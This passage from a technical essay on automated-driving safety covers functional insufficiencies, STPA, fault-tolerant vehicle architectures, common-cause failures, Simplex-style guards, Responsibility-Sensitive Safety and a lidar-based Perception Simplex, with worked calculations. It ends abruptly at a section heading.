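An insufficiency does harm only under a triggering condition, which is a combination of circumstances that makes the component produce a hazardous output. At the crossing, the condition might be a wheelchair user, low sun that comes into the camera's view halfway through the turn, or a pedestrian carrying a large sheet of cardboard. Engineers proceed roughly as follows:

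1. They describe the design, the ODD and the intended behaviour.
2. They list hazardous departures from that behaviour, often by applying guide words such as "no", "less" and "more" to each action. "No braking" endangers the pedestrian, and "more braking" endangers a cyclist behind the car.
3. They rate severity, exposure and controllability and set acceptance criteria.
4. They search for the insufficiencies and triggering conditions that could cause each departure, and estimate how likely they are.
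5. They change the design or restrict the ODD if the risk is too high. Otherwise they test the known dangerous scenarios, explore for unknown ones and keep looking after release.

The acceptance criteria let engineers translate a target for the whole car into a requirement for one component. In this example the figures are invented. Suppose the developer allots a tenth of the EU figure, 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour, to turns across crossings. The car makes two turns an hour across an occupied crossing, and one failure to give way in 100 kills someone. The car may then fail to give way on at most

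10⁻⁸ / (2 × 0.01) = 5 × 10⁻⁷ of those turns,

or one in two million. If a wheelchair user is on the crossing in one turn out of 500 and the detector always misses them, the car fails on 2 × 10⁻³ of the turns, which is 4,000 times the limit. Even if it were perfect with everyone else, it could miss only one wheelchair user in 4,000. A test set with the same mix of people would show a detector that was right 99.8% of the time.

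The calculation can include only the triggering conditions that someone has identified, so its accuracy depends heavily on the exploration in the fifth step.

### Unsafe control with no broken part

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed a method that does not start from components at all. She argues that many accidents arise from interactions between parts that all do what their designers intended. In her Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), engineers first list the losses they want to prevent, then draw the system as a set of controllers that issue commands and receive feedback. People can be controllers too. For each command, the engineers ask how it could be unsafe:

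| How a command can be unsafe | At the crossing |
|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The planner does not brake for someone on the crossing |
| Given when it causes a hazard | The planner brakes hard for someone who is only waiting, with a cyclist close behind |
| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | The planner gives way only after the car has blocked the crossing |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The planner releases the brakes when one pedestrian has passed, while a second is hidden behind the first |

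Finally, they look for the reasons a controller might issue that command. A common one is that its picture of the situation is wrong.

An early collision in Mountain View, California, shows the kind of problem this analysis can find. Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2018), in *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?*, used STPA to draw a control structure that includes the drivers of other cars, and mapped reported failures onto it. A Waymo prototype signalled a right turn, slowed down and stopped at the junction, then crept forward so that its sensors could see the cross traffic. The driver behind thought it was completing the turn, moved off and hit it. That driver was legally responsible, although the researchers thought that the automated car bore a significant share of the blame. Creeping forward was sensible, and the report describes no broken part. The danger was that another driver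 would misread the movement, and inspecting the brakes or measuring the detector's accuracy would not have revealed it.

STPA does not show how often an unsafe command will occur, so engineers still need estimates like those above to compare with a target. It also depends on the analysts' knowledge of the system. Banerjee and colleagues had to reconstruct the car's structure from public documents because manufacturers had not disclosed their designs.

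### Whether a functional insufficiency is a fault

The car industry distinguishes insufficiencies from faults. EU rules define a fault as an "abnormal condition" that can cause a failure, and treat a missed detection as a hazard that arises "without system faults". The older definition of a fault by Avižienis and colleagues is broader and covers the missing wheelchairs.

Czarnecki and Kuwajima come close to the older usage when they write of "safety faults" that stem from insufficiencies. STEAM, their refinement of the cause-and-effect model in ISO 21448, matches the classic chain almost link for link:

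| Classic chain | STEAM | At the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Dormant fault | Functional insufficiency | The training images include no wheelchairs |
| Activation | Triggering condition | A wheelchair user enters the crossing |
| Error | Hazardous error sequence | The detector misses the person in one camera frame after another |
| Failure | Hazardous behaviour | The car does not give way |

Their main addition is the word "sequence". Missing an obstacle in a single frame rarely does harm, because the car can brake slightly harder a moment later. Their companion method, MoSAFE, works backwards from a crash to calculate how many errors are too many. In one example, a car travelling at 15 metres per second starts braking gently for a stationary vehicle 117.5 metres ahead. Interruptions to the braking that total less than 1.97 seconds cannot cause a collision. If they total more than 3.57 seconds,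 the collision may be in the highest severity class. Timing also matters, since one badly timed interruption of 2.39 seconds leads to the same 6 metres per second impact as two that total 4 seconds. For the detector in an experimental car, Czarnecki and Kuwajima translated the no-collision limit into fewer than 24 misses in 56 consecutive frames.

The miss rate per frame is a poor measure of safety because it doesn't show how the misses are distributed. Suppose a detector misses 3% of frames. If the misses are independent, the probability of 24 or more in 56 frames is below 10⁻²¹, and the detector is safe for this purpose. A detector that misses the same 3% of people in every frame has the same miss rate, but it exceeds the limit on three approaches out of 100.

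So a functional insufficiency is a fault in the old sense, though an awkward one. Every detector misses something, and whether its misses amount to a fault depends on the limit that engineers derive from the safety target. Errors in prediction and planning are hard even to define because, as Czarnecki and Kuwajima point out, several futures or manoeuvres may be reasonable, whereas perception has a true answer to compare with. Their backward analysis stops at the learned component, for which it produces a limit on error sequences that testers then have to check. It does not work for systems made up mainly of neural networks, because engineers cannot interpret the networks' internal signals.

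### Causes recorded in the field

Field records can show whether engineers are looking for the right causes. Banerjee and colleagues studied the reports that companies testing automated cars in California had to file between September 2014 and November 2016. The reports covered 144 cars, about 1.1 million miles, 42 accidents and 5,328 disengagements, in which control passed from the software to a human test driver. The researchers scanned the reports, built a dictionary of phrases from them, and used a program to assign each disengagement a cause. For example, "software module froze" was assigned to the computing system and "didn't see the lead vehicle" to machine learning.

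The study attributed 64% of disengagements to machine learning, with about 44% in perception and 20% in planning and control. Hardware and conventional software accounted for about 34%. These percentages leave out Tesla, because nearly all of its reports were too vague to classify. They also depend on counting outside events, such as undetected roadworks or sun glare, as perception problems.

The pooled figures hide large differences between companies. Waymo drove 95% of the miles but reported only 9% of the disengagements, while Mercedes-Benz and Bosch drove 0.4% of the miles and reported nearly two thirds of the disengagements. Volkswagen attributed 83% of its disengagements to the computing system. The paper's text describes system faults as the larger share of Waymo's disengagements, but its table attributes 36% to them and 64% to machine learning. The study is now mainly of historical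 interest because it describes prototypes from a decade ago with a person behind the wheel.

Later work on the Californian reports supports similar conclusions but adds little precision. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) summarises several studies, each with its own categories, in which perception, planning and other system problems caused over half of disengagements. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes an analysis of reports from 2017 to 2021, which found that human error, system failures, surrounding vehicles and the road all contributed. Many of those reports were too repetitive and had too little detail for anyone to reconstruct what had happened.

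Reporting is also biased. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that a sensor failure may never appear in the record if another component compensates for it, or if nobody notices it and no crash follows. Failing to detect a wheelchair user on an empty stretch of crossing, for example, leaves no trace. The reports are therefore decent evidence that perception was a leading cause of the problems people noticed, but they are poor evidence about dangerous errors that went undetected.

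Thierauf and Scheutz, in *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems* (2026), analysed 445 deployments of Sentry, an autonomous underwater vehicle that surveys the deep sea, covering about 5,400 hours. Its operators write a short account of every dive, and two language models classified these accounts. The models disagreed on 123 of the 387 classifications, and the researchers settled those.

| Outcome | Deployments | Share |
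|---|---|---|
| No problems | 253 | 56.9% |
| Departed from the plan but completed the mission | 168 | 37.8% |
| Aborted | 24 | 5.4% |

That is about one abort every 225 hours. Hardware was the most common cause of trouble, which is unsurprising for a machine under great mechanical stress, but it did not account for a majority. Software, the environment and human mistakes all contributed substantially. Thierauf and Scheutz do not give a percentage for each cause, and none of their four categories is specific to learned components, so we cannot tell from the study how often those components are to blame in robots.

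Assigning each failure to a single category can also oversimplify it. On one dive, operators had attached a methane sensor to one side of Sentry, and its drag made the vehicle wander off its survey lines at speeds above 0.6 metres per second. The operators ran the following dives more slowly. The sensor, thrusters and control software may all have been working correctly. An analyst could attribute the problem to hardware, software or human error, while one using STPA would attribute it to a controller whose model of the vehicle was no longer accurate.

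Seven out of eight troubled deployments still achieved their main scientific objectives, often because the on-board software or an operator dealt with the problem. Sentry's operators could also correct some problems after a dive. A driverless car that loses a sensor halfway through a turn has a few seconds to respond and no driver to take over.

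## Choose an architecture that survives component failures

A lane-keeping assistant can switch itself off when it fails, because the driver is still holding the wheel. A level 4 car has no driver to hand over to, and Törngren, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving*, warn that stopping where it is could be risky, for example in a tunnel. To reach a better place, the car still needs steering, brakes, power and some view of the road. It therefore has to be fail-operational, meaning that its essential functions keep running after a component has failed.

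### What has to keep working

Engineers use the word "fail-operational" inconsistently. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, found that some authors expect a fail-operational system to carry on as if nothing had happened, while others only expect it to keep a core function going until it reaches a safe state. They propose a stricter vocabulary:

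| Term | Behaviour after a given combination of faults |
|---|---|
| Fail-operational | Provides its function with at least its normal performance, safely |
| Fail-degraded | Provides its function with less than its normal performance, safely |
| Fail-safe | Stops providing its function and moves to a defined, safe condition |
| Fail-unsafe | Cannot stay safe |

Under these definitions, a car that pulls over after losing its main computer is fail-safe, although its steering must be at least fail-degraded for it to do so. Most designers of whole vehicles use "fail-operational" in the looser sense, which includes that car.

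Each term applies to a system and a particular combination of faults. Suppose two electric motors steer the front wheels and one cuts out. If the other can supply all the torque the car needs, the steering is fail-operational for that fault. If it can supply only part, the steering is fail-degraded, provided the car can still drive safely. If both motors cut out, the same steering may be fail-unsafe. A developer who calls a car fail-operational should therefore say which faults the label covers.

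Nobody can list every fault in a car's computers, so engineers divide the system into fault-containment units, parts that may fail as a whole but do not directly damage the others when they do. TrustMotion's *E/E Architectures on the Way to Level 4*, written by Wilfried Steiner of the supplier TTTech, gives the example of a driving computer with a special chip for recognising objects. If the chip fails, engineers treat the entire computer as faulty and assume that it may send out anything. This is pessimistic, but it reduces thousands of possible faults to a handful of cases that they can check one by one. The method works only if the units fail independently. For example, two computers on one power supply count as a single unit for power failures, because both would fail together.

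Steiner suggests that a level 4 system should fail at most once in 10⁸ hours, or roughly once in 10,000 years of continuous driving. Chips and software fail far more often, so the reliability has to come from how engineers combine them.

### Three channels and a vote

*Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems* (Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues, 2026) compares four designs that an industry working group selected as representative. Each design combines complex units, which can fail silently or erratically, with simple units, which are small enough for engineers to verify completely. Each also stores a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as a controlled deceleration, for when no unit can supply anything better. This manoeuvre may not work, because the car carries it out without making a new plan.

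The oldest idea is triple modular redundancy, in which three channels each do the whole job:

1. Each channel turns sensor data into steering and braking commands, using different software from the others.
2. Two identical, simple voters compare the three outputs.
3. If at least two outputs are similar enough, the voters forward the majority's command.
4. If no two outputs agree, the voters stay silent and the car makes its stored stop.
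5. If only one channel still produces any output, the voters follow it.

The car keeps driving if one of its three channels stops producing output or becomes erratic, because the other two still agree and can outvote a faulty one. The passengers would not notice either failure. The car is in danger if two erratic channels happen to agree, or if the last surviving channel is erratic.

Voting suits calculations that have one right answer, but driving decisions often have several. The patent *Fault-tolerant method and device for controlling an autonomous technical system* (Poledna, Niedrist et al., 2019) gives the example of a boulder in the road. One channel plans to pass it on the left and another on the right. Both plans are correct, but a voter cannot distinguish their disagreement from a fault. Averaging the two paths would steer the car into the boulder. Running identical software in every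 channel would remove most of these disagreements, but then one design fault could make all three channels fail at once.

Poledna and colleagues' remedy is to have a simple decider, rather than the complex software, choose the trajectory. Each channel proposes several trajectories and rates them for safety and progress, and the decider picks one that at least two channels have proposed and rated well. Both channels can then propose both ways round the boulder, which should make deadlock rarer. The decider still has to judge when two slightly different curves count as the same proposal.

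### Doers, checkers and fallbacks

The other three designs avoid the vote by giving the channels different jobs. A doer drives, a checker checks whether the doer's output is safe, and a fallback stops the car. The designs differ mainly in what each checker monitors and what happens when a backup fails.

Hermann Kopetz, a computer scientist who is also one of the inventors named on the boulder patent, proposed the channel-wise version. It works in a repeating cycle:

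1. The primary system plans a trajectory for normal driving, and the fallback system plans one that ends in a safe stop.
2. A monitor builds its own picture of the surroundings and judges both trajectories.
3. A decision system, made of two simple units, forwards the primary's trajectory if the monitor approves it. Otherwise it forwards the fallback's.
4. The decision system also sends back to the monitor what it received, which exposes a primary that has sent different trajectories to different units.

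If the primary goes silent or behaves erratically, the fallback stops the car. If the fallback fails, the primary is notified and stops the car itself. If the monitor goes silent, nothing can approve a trajectory, so the car carries out its stored stop. Almost any failure therefore ends the journey. TrustMotion reports that an exhaustive computer search of the possible failure scenarios showed this design to be safe. Such a search can establish that the switching logic is right if the units fail separately, but not that the monitor will recognise a wheelchair user.

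The layer-wise version comes from a patent by Koopman, Wagner and colleagues (2021), *Safety Architecture for Autonomous Vehicles*. It has two doers, each with its own checker, called a safety gate. The primary doer drives normally, and the "safing" doer continuously prepares a way to stop. A selector takes the primary trajectory if it has passed its gate, the safing trajectory if only that one has passed, and a default stop if neither has. The safing gate also buffers the last good trajectory, so the car can follow it if the safing doer suddenly produces a bad one. If the primary stops producing output or its gate rejects an erratic output, the safing layer stops the car. If the safing layer fails, the car keeps driving on the primary alone.

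The fourth design, AD-EYE, grew out of work at KTH in Stockholm. Channel 1 drives the car. Channel 2a monitors it with simpler perception and continuously sets a "permissive envelope", the limits within which channel 1 may operate. If channel 1 goes silent or leaves the envelope, channel 2b takes over and stops the car. In *AD-EYE*, Mohan and Törngren (2019) fix the priority so that the safety channel can always override the nominal one. Their simulations tested the switching but not the perception, because they gave the safety channel the true state of the surroundings. In the version that Drago and colleagues modelled, nothing checks channel 2b, so an erratic fault there can go unnoticed until the channel is needed.

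| Design | The unit that is driving goes silent | The unit that is driving turns erratic | The fallback fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three channels with voting | Drives on | Outvotes it and drives on | Has no separate fallback |
| Channel-wise | Fallback stops the car | Monitor rejects the output, fallback stops the car | Primary stops the car |
| Layer-wise | Safing layer stops the car | Gate rejects the output, safing layer stops the car | Drives on without a backup |
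| AD-EYE | Channel 2b stops the car | Output leaves the envelope, channel 2b stops the car | Channel 1 stops the car if 2b is silent; otherwise the car may drive on unaware |

The "erratic" column assumes that the checker is working and recognises the bad output, which is a problem of its own for learned components.

### When failures share a cause

All four designs depend on the units failing separately. Take three channels that each fail once in 100,000 hours (10⁻⁵ per hour), and let the car drive for ten hours between inspections. Each channel then has a probability of failure of 10⁻⁴. If an eighth of failures come from a cause that all three share, the other seven eighths are independent, with a probability of 8.75 × 10⁻⁵ per channel. Two channels can fail independently in three ways (first and second, first and third, second and third), so the probability of an independent double failure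 is about

3 × (8.75 × 10⁻⁵)² ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁸.

The shared cause strikes with a probability of

⅛ × 10⁻⁵ per hour × 10 hours ≈ 1 × 10⁻⁵,

which is more than 500 times as high. With completely independent failures, losing two channels would be over 3,000 times less likely than losing a single computer. With one failure in eight shared, it is only eight times less likely. A fourth or fifth channel open to the same cause would not help.

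These are probabilities of losing channels, and many such losses would end in a stop rather than a crash. Still, they show that effort should go into preventing shared failures. To keep shared failures below 10⁻⁸ per hour, the hardware limit for the highest automotive integrity level, no more than one channel failure in 1,000 could have a common cause. Shared causes include a power supply, a software library, dirty water over all the cameras, and a set of training images without wheelchairs. The working group that selected the four designs is now asking how a developer could argue that subsystems are independent enough, and Fraunhofer IKS's *Safetronic 2024* (2024) calls ensuring that independence a key challenge. Engineers have to measure how often differently built channels actually fail together.

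### The 2026 comparison

Drago and colleagues put the four designs into a common mathematical model, a stochastic activity network. Tokens represent working units, and random events remove them at set rates. Every simulated car starts in a working state and eventually enters a safe state (a controlled stop) or an unsafe one (loss of control or a hazard). The scenario is a level 4 motorway pilot, and the main assumptions are these:

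| Quantity | Baseline | Range tested |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate of each complex unit | 10⁻⁵ per hour | Fixed |
| Failure rate of each simple unit | 10⁻⁶ per hour | Fixed |
| Share of complex-unit failures that are independent | 87.5% | 80% to 95% |
| Share of complex-unit failures that are erratic | 30% | 10% to 50% |
| Chance that the stored stop succeeds | 85% | 75% to 95% |
| Rate at which healthy voting channels fail to agree | 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁶ per hour | As baseline |

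(The paper's text gives 85% instead of 80% as the lowest independent share.)

No design came out best on every measure:

| Measure | Best | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| Safest in service: least likely to have become unsafe by a given time, up to 35,000 hours | Layer-wise | Channel-wise |
| Most available: most likely to be still driving | Voting, if healthy channels seldom disagree | Layer-wise |
| Most likely to end in a safe stop, however long that takes | AD-EYE | Channel-wise |

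The safest design in service is not the one most likely to end its service safely. Invented figures show how this can happen. Suppose that by some date 60 of 100 cars of a cautious design have ended their service, six of them unsafely, while 30 of 100 cars of a persistent design have ended theirs, five of them unsafely. The persistent design has had fewer unsafe endings so far, but a larger share of its endings were unsafe (one in six, compared with one in ten for the cautious design). The layer-wise design is persistent in this way because it keeps driving after its safing layer has failed, which postpones the end of service but leaves the car exposed to the next failure.

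Voting did worst on both safety and availability at the highest disagreement rate. A rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour means one deadlock in 10,000 hours, which is already three to four times as frequent as all channel failures combined, and each deadlock forces the car to rely on its stored stop, which may not be safe. Drago and colleagues assumed these rates, and planners that meet a double-parked van every few minutes could plausibly disagree much more often, which would make plain voting a poor choice for a city.

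In the sensitivity analysis, AD-EYE and the channel-wise design ran for longer on average when more of the failures were erratic. This was partly because a monitor that fails silently forces an immediate stop, while one that fails erratically may not, and because AD-EYE keeps driving with an undetected fault in channel 2b. The longer running time is therefore not an advantage. For voting and the layer-wise design, more erratic failures meant more unsafe endings, especially for the layer-wise design. A better stored stop helped AD-EYE and the channel-wise design most, since they rely on it most.

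Varying the share of common-cause failures hardly changed the proportion of safe endings or the ranking by running time, and cars with more common-cause failures ran for longer. This differs from the arithmetic above because the study covers a much longer period. Its model has no repair, so a car drives 35,000 hours, or seven years for a robotaxi that works 5,000 hours a year, without anyone replacing a broken unit. Over that time, three channels with the baseline rates have about a 17% chance of at least two independent failures and only a 4% chance of a common-cause failure. Over ten hours, a common-cause failure is far more likely than two independent ones. The ten-hour comparison is the relevant one for an operator who inspects the fleet every night, who should not conclude from the study that common causes are unimportant.

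Repair could also change how the designs rank. The layer-wise design's main weakness is that the vehicle keeps driving with a broken backup, which would matter much less if a mechanic replaced the backup that evening.

The study is also limited by its assumed failure rates, which come from preliminary estimates agreed with the industry working group, and nobody has checked the model against real vehicles. Drago and colleagues reasonably present the results as comparisons, not predictions. But even the comparison is biased against the checker designs, because the model assigns doers and checkers the same failure rate. Koopman and colleagues intended their gates to be much simpler than the doers and built to a higher standard, so the model omits the checker designs' main advantage. A constant failure rate also doesn't describe a detector that fails only when a wheelchair user appears.

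Two of the five authors work for TTTech Auto, a supplier that analyses safety architectures for clients and owns the patent with the boulder, which is a reason for caution about the choice of designs and assumptions. But the results do not obviously favour the company, because the channel-wise design that its researchers have promoted did not come first on any measure.

### Separate parts or one network

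The four designs specify which units a car has, but the developer can either build the driving channel from separate stages or train it as a single end-to-end network.

In a talk to the dependability working group, Steiner (2026, *Intelligent Vehicle Dependability and Security*) called the decomposable architecture "likely the better choice" for assurance. Engineers can test its separate stages one at a time and look for the one that went wrong, whereas a single network can only be verified as a whole. Separate stages also let the car check itself as it drives. It uses its model of the world to predict what its sensors should measure a moment later, then compares the prediction with the actual measurements.

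One argument for a single network is that a readable interface between stages leaves out useful information. An object list might contain "pedestrian, 20 metres, standing" but omit that she is leaning forward and looking at her phone. Training the stages separately may also improve a detector's score without improving the driving, whereas end-to-end training adjusts the whole network to improve the final trajectory. Such a network might even brake for the wheelchair user, because it doesn't have to classify the person as a pedestrian or street furniture. However, an assessor could not tell by examining the network's internals whether it had learned to do so.

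Splitting a system into stages helps less than it seems to if the stages are learned. *Autonomous Systems Dependability in the era of AI* (Ranjbar, Raveendiran and colleagues, 2026) lists non-determinism, dependence on data and a lack of formal guarantees as obstacles to certifying learned components. A learned pedestrian detector has all three, even when it is a separate stage.

The two sides are closer on architecture than on testing. Koopman and colleagues designed their gates so that the doer could be any algorithm, including one that fails in arbitrarily bad ways. An end-to-end network could therefore drive as the primary, as long as the checker and the fallback are separate from it and have their own view of the road. The designs rule out using one network for all three jobs, because it would be a single fault-containment unit. Steiner's case rests on expert judgement, and settling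 the matter would take failure data from both kinds of car on the same roads.

### What redundancy costs

Extra channels add expense, weight and power consumption, and they also need testing. Designers can save components by duplicating only some parts, but they then have to verify more complicated software. *Experiences from Large-Scale Model Checking* (2020) describes a vehicle control system that avoids full redundancy and so needs logic to switch between a normal mode and three fallback channels, depending on what has broken.

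Ferreira and Fallahi argue in *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) that the amount of redundancy a car needs depends on what it has to do after a failure. They modelled a hypothetical level 4 car with 18 elements, including eight sensors. When the car had to keep driving after losing a type of sensor, the design failed their safety test in six cases, of which the worst was a radar failure in fog. The same hardware passed once they allowed the car to make a minimal risk manoeuvre after a camera, lidar or radar failure.

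Even then, the rear camera was the only element that could be removed on its own, and no pair of elements could be removed. The largest saving, 5.55% of lifetime cost, came from removing the rear lidar and giving part of its work to the front lidar. All the inputs are invented, so the percentage is not an estimate for real cars. The calculation also leaves out the cost of towing and of stranded passengers, which would rise if cars stopped more often.

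The hardware part of the objection is probably weakening. A table in Steiner's slides shows the price of a lidar falling from at least $60,000 around 2010 to between $150 and $500 in 2025, although an AI assistant generated the table. Software costs are harder to reduce. Koopman and colleagues say that writing different versions of a program to a safety-critical standard at least doubles the development cost, and that engineers may not know how to write even one version of autonomy software to that standard.

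## Guard a learned component with one that can be verified

Engineers can write a small component to a safety-critical standard and let it overrule the rest of a car's autonomy software, which then doesn't have to meet that standard. The doer/checker designs apply this idea but leave open what a checker should check, how early it has to act and where it gets its information.

### The Simplex design

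Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, gave the idea its best-known form in his 2001 article "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". His Simplex architecture switches between a complex controller that performs well but that nobody can verify and a simple controller that performs less well but that engineers have verified. Crenshaw (2008), whose doctoral committee Sha chaired, describes the result as a system with the safety of the simple controller and the features of the complex one.

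*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the principle with sorting. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct but cannot prove the same of a fast one. They run the fast program inside a verified wrapper that lets it rearrange the items in a list but not add, delete or change any. When the fast program finishes, the wrapper checks that the list is in order. If it is not, or if the fast program has run out of time, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the final list is correct whatever the fast program does.

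Driving is harder, because no quick check can show that a steering command is the right one. In Sha's solution, the switch predicts the state that the command would produce and accepts the command if the simple controller could still keep the system safe from there. Sha finds the same principle in the Boeing 777, which backs up its sophisticated normal flight-control software with a secondary controller that uses control laws from the older 747. The normal software should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the older laws can handle.

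The design works only if faults in the complex controller cannot corrupt the simple one or the switch, and if the simple controller always runs on time. Engineers have to verify both properties as well as the simple controller itself.

### The recoverable set

The recoverable set contains all the states from which the simple controller can keep the system safe from then on. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the simple controller might do nothing but brake. If the car's speed is v, its brakes take a time τ to respond and they then slow it at a rate b, its distance d from the obstacle must satisfy

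d ≥ vτ + v²/(2b).

At 12 metres per second (43 km/h), the car needs 15 metres to stop: 3 metres during the 0.25-second delay and 12 metres while braking at 6 m/s².

The switch has to act before the car reaches that limit. If the switch decides every tenth of a second, and the complex controller commands an acceleration of 2 m/s² until the next decision, the car will travel 1.2 metres and reach 12.2 m/s. It then needs 15.5 metres to stop, so the switch must reject the command unless the obstacle is at least 16.7 metres away. If the switch acts a tenth of a second after the car passes the 15-metre limit at 12 m/s, the car will hit the obstacle at 3.8 m/s (14 km/h).

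Bloomfield and Rushby point out that engineers can also confine many robots to "virtual cages", like the drone's block of airspace. Researchers at LAAS have worked on synthesising safety monitors for robots, in which a computer derives the guard's rules. For example, a wheeled robot could tip over if it drives fast with its arm extended. An engineer describes the robot by its speed (slow or fast) and arm position (folded or extended), marks the one dangerous combination, and specifies that the guard can lock the arm or limit the speed. A program then searches for rules that make the dangerous combination unreachable but leave the other three available.

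The guard has to lock the arm slightly before the robot becomes fast. If it only locked the arm when the robot was fast and limited the speed when the arm was extended, a slow robot with a folded arm could speed up and extend its arm at the same moment. Locking the arm permanently would also be safe, but it would make the robot useless. A guard therefore also needs what *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) calls "permissiveness", which is how freely a system can operate without violating its safety constraints.

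### A safe following distance

Other vehicles move, so a car's guard needs assumptions about what they might do. The best-known set is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed at the driver-assistance company Mobileye and described in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). A car with traffic on all sides cannot guarantee that nobody will hit it, so the goal is a car that never causes a collision. RSS turns the legal duty of care into five rules: do not hit anyone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on right of way, take care where visibility is limited, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

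The first rule leads to a minimum distance between a rear car and the car in front:

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_r) − v_f²/(2b_f),

or zero if the result is negative. Here both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the rear car's response time ρ is 0.5 seconds, its greatest acceleration a during that time is 2 m/s², the rear car then brakes at no less than b_r = 4 m/s², and the front car brakes at no more than b_f = 8 m/s².

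| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| v_r ρ | Distance the rear car covers at its original speed before it responds | 10 m |
| ½aρ² | Extra distance if it is accelerating during that time | 0.25 m |
| (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_r) | Its braking distance from the higher speed of 21 m/s | 55.1 m |
| v_f²/(2b_f) | The front car's braking distance, which the formula subtracts | 25 m |

The result is 40.4 metres, or a gap of about two seconds. When the gap is shorter, RSS requires the rear car to make a "proper response". The car may accelerate at up to 2 m/s² for the first half second, and must then brake at 4 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again.

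A short proof shows that this prevents a rear-end collision. In the worst case, the gap is smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped, and the formula prevents a collision at both points. A car that starts with a safe gap therefore stays safe through its first dangerous moment, and the same argument applies to every later one. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) treats RSS as a case of Simplex, in which the distance condition controls the switch and the proper response is the simple controller. According to *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), the benefit is that the car can assess future safety by checking a condition on quantities it can measure now.

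The proof depends on all four limits. The developer can test three of them, because they describe the rear car's own response time, acceleration and braking. The fourth is how hard the front car can brake, which the rear car has no way to find out. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops five metres sooner, and a rear car that follows the rule exactly but brakes no harder than the rule requires will hit it at 6.3 m/s (23 km/h). The proof also assumes that the front car does not reverse.

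Developers could avoid guessing how hard the front car will brake by assuming it could stop instantly, but the minimum gap would then be 65 metres, and in dense traffic other drivers would keep moving into the gap. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose the values for such assumptions, because the values determine what one driver may expect of another.

RSS stays usable in traffic partly because the car calculates a separate limit for each other vehicle and obeys the strictest. RSS sets minimum distances both lengthwise and sideways, and *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) explains that a situation counts as dangerous only if both distances are too short. A lorry that is far enough to the side in the next lane therefore does not make the car brake.

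### A guard with its own perception

RSS uses the same object list as the driving software. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that it therefore cannot protect a pedestrian who is missing from that list. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the guard its own lidar detector, which uses no machine learning.

They chose the problem after reviewing fatal crashes of cars under automated control. In all four crashes with public investigation reports, the software failed to detect something in the car's path or disregarded it. One was the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across the road. Bloomfield and Rushby recount that the car's sensors first registered her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and never determined her path. A car can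 brake for an obstacle without identifying it, so Bansal and colleagues require their guard to find only how far away the obstacle is and which line on the road the car must not cross.

The detector uses an existing algorithm called Depth Clustering:

1. The lidar sends out a vertical stack of laser beams, each at a different angle, and measures how far each one travels.
2. The algorithm assumes that the lowest beam hits the ground.
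3. Working upwards, it calculates the slope between each point and the one below.
4. If the slope changes by more than 10 degrees, it marks the upper point as part of an obstacle.

The slope is close to zero along a flat road and jumps where the beams meet an upright surface. Because this is ordinary geometry, Bansal and colleagues could prove how tall an obstacle must be at each distance for the algorithm to find it. These heights and distances form the detection region. The proof assumes that solid surfaces reflect the beams back, that at least one beam hits the ground in front of the obstacle, and that the obstacle is wide enough for a beam to hit it. For the lidar on Waymo's cars, the minimum width is 17 centimetres at 75 metres.

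The region determines a maximum safe speed. If the guard has a distance D in which to stop, a braking rate a and a computing delay L, the limit is

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL.

For a simulated car with braking of 7.5 m/s², a delay of 0.01 seconds and obstacles at least 0.75 metres tall, Bansal and colleagues obtained a speed limit of 17.71 m/s (64 km/h). This implies that the guard has only about 21 metres in which to stop the car, although the lidar's range is 100 metres. The delay is optimistic, since the worst times they measured for the guard's software add up to 0.048 seconds, but using that figure lowers the limit only to about 17.4 m/s. Weather has a much larger effect. Their rule of thumb reduces the lidar's range tenfold in haze and a hundredfold in dense fog, which would lower the limit to about 12 m/s in haze and 3.6 m/s in dense fog.

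The researchers tested the detector on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by Waymo's cars. These contained 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a collision risk and were far enough away for the main lidar. In an automatic comparison, the detector appeared to miss 163 of them. After inspecting those by hand, the researchers attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and ten to a vehicle that the algorithm had split in two, so they counted no real misses. This is encouraging, but they judged the doubtful cases themselves. Even 7,565 independent successes would show only that the miss rate is probably below one in 2,500, and successive views of the same car are not independent.

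They also ran 2,400 simulations in which the car approached a stationary vehicle at various speeds and distances. They deleted the vehicle from the learned detector's output in a third of the runs. The guarded car did as well below the speed limit as one that braked from the first moment, but it had more collisions above the limit.

The guarantee covers only obstacles that the learned detector has missed and that are stationary or moving away. At the crossing, the detector labels the wheelchair user as street furniture, so the object list contains an obstacle in the right place. The guard therefore finds nothing missing and does not intervene, even though the planner, relying on that label, expects the wheelchair user to stay still.

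### Letting the guard use learned outputs

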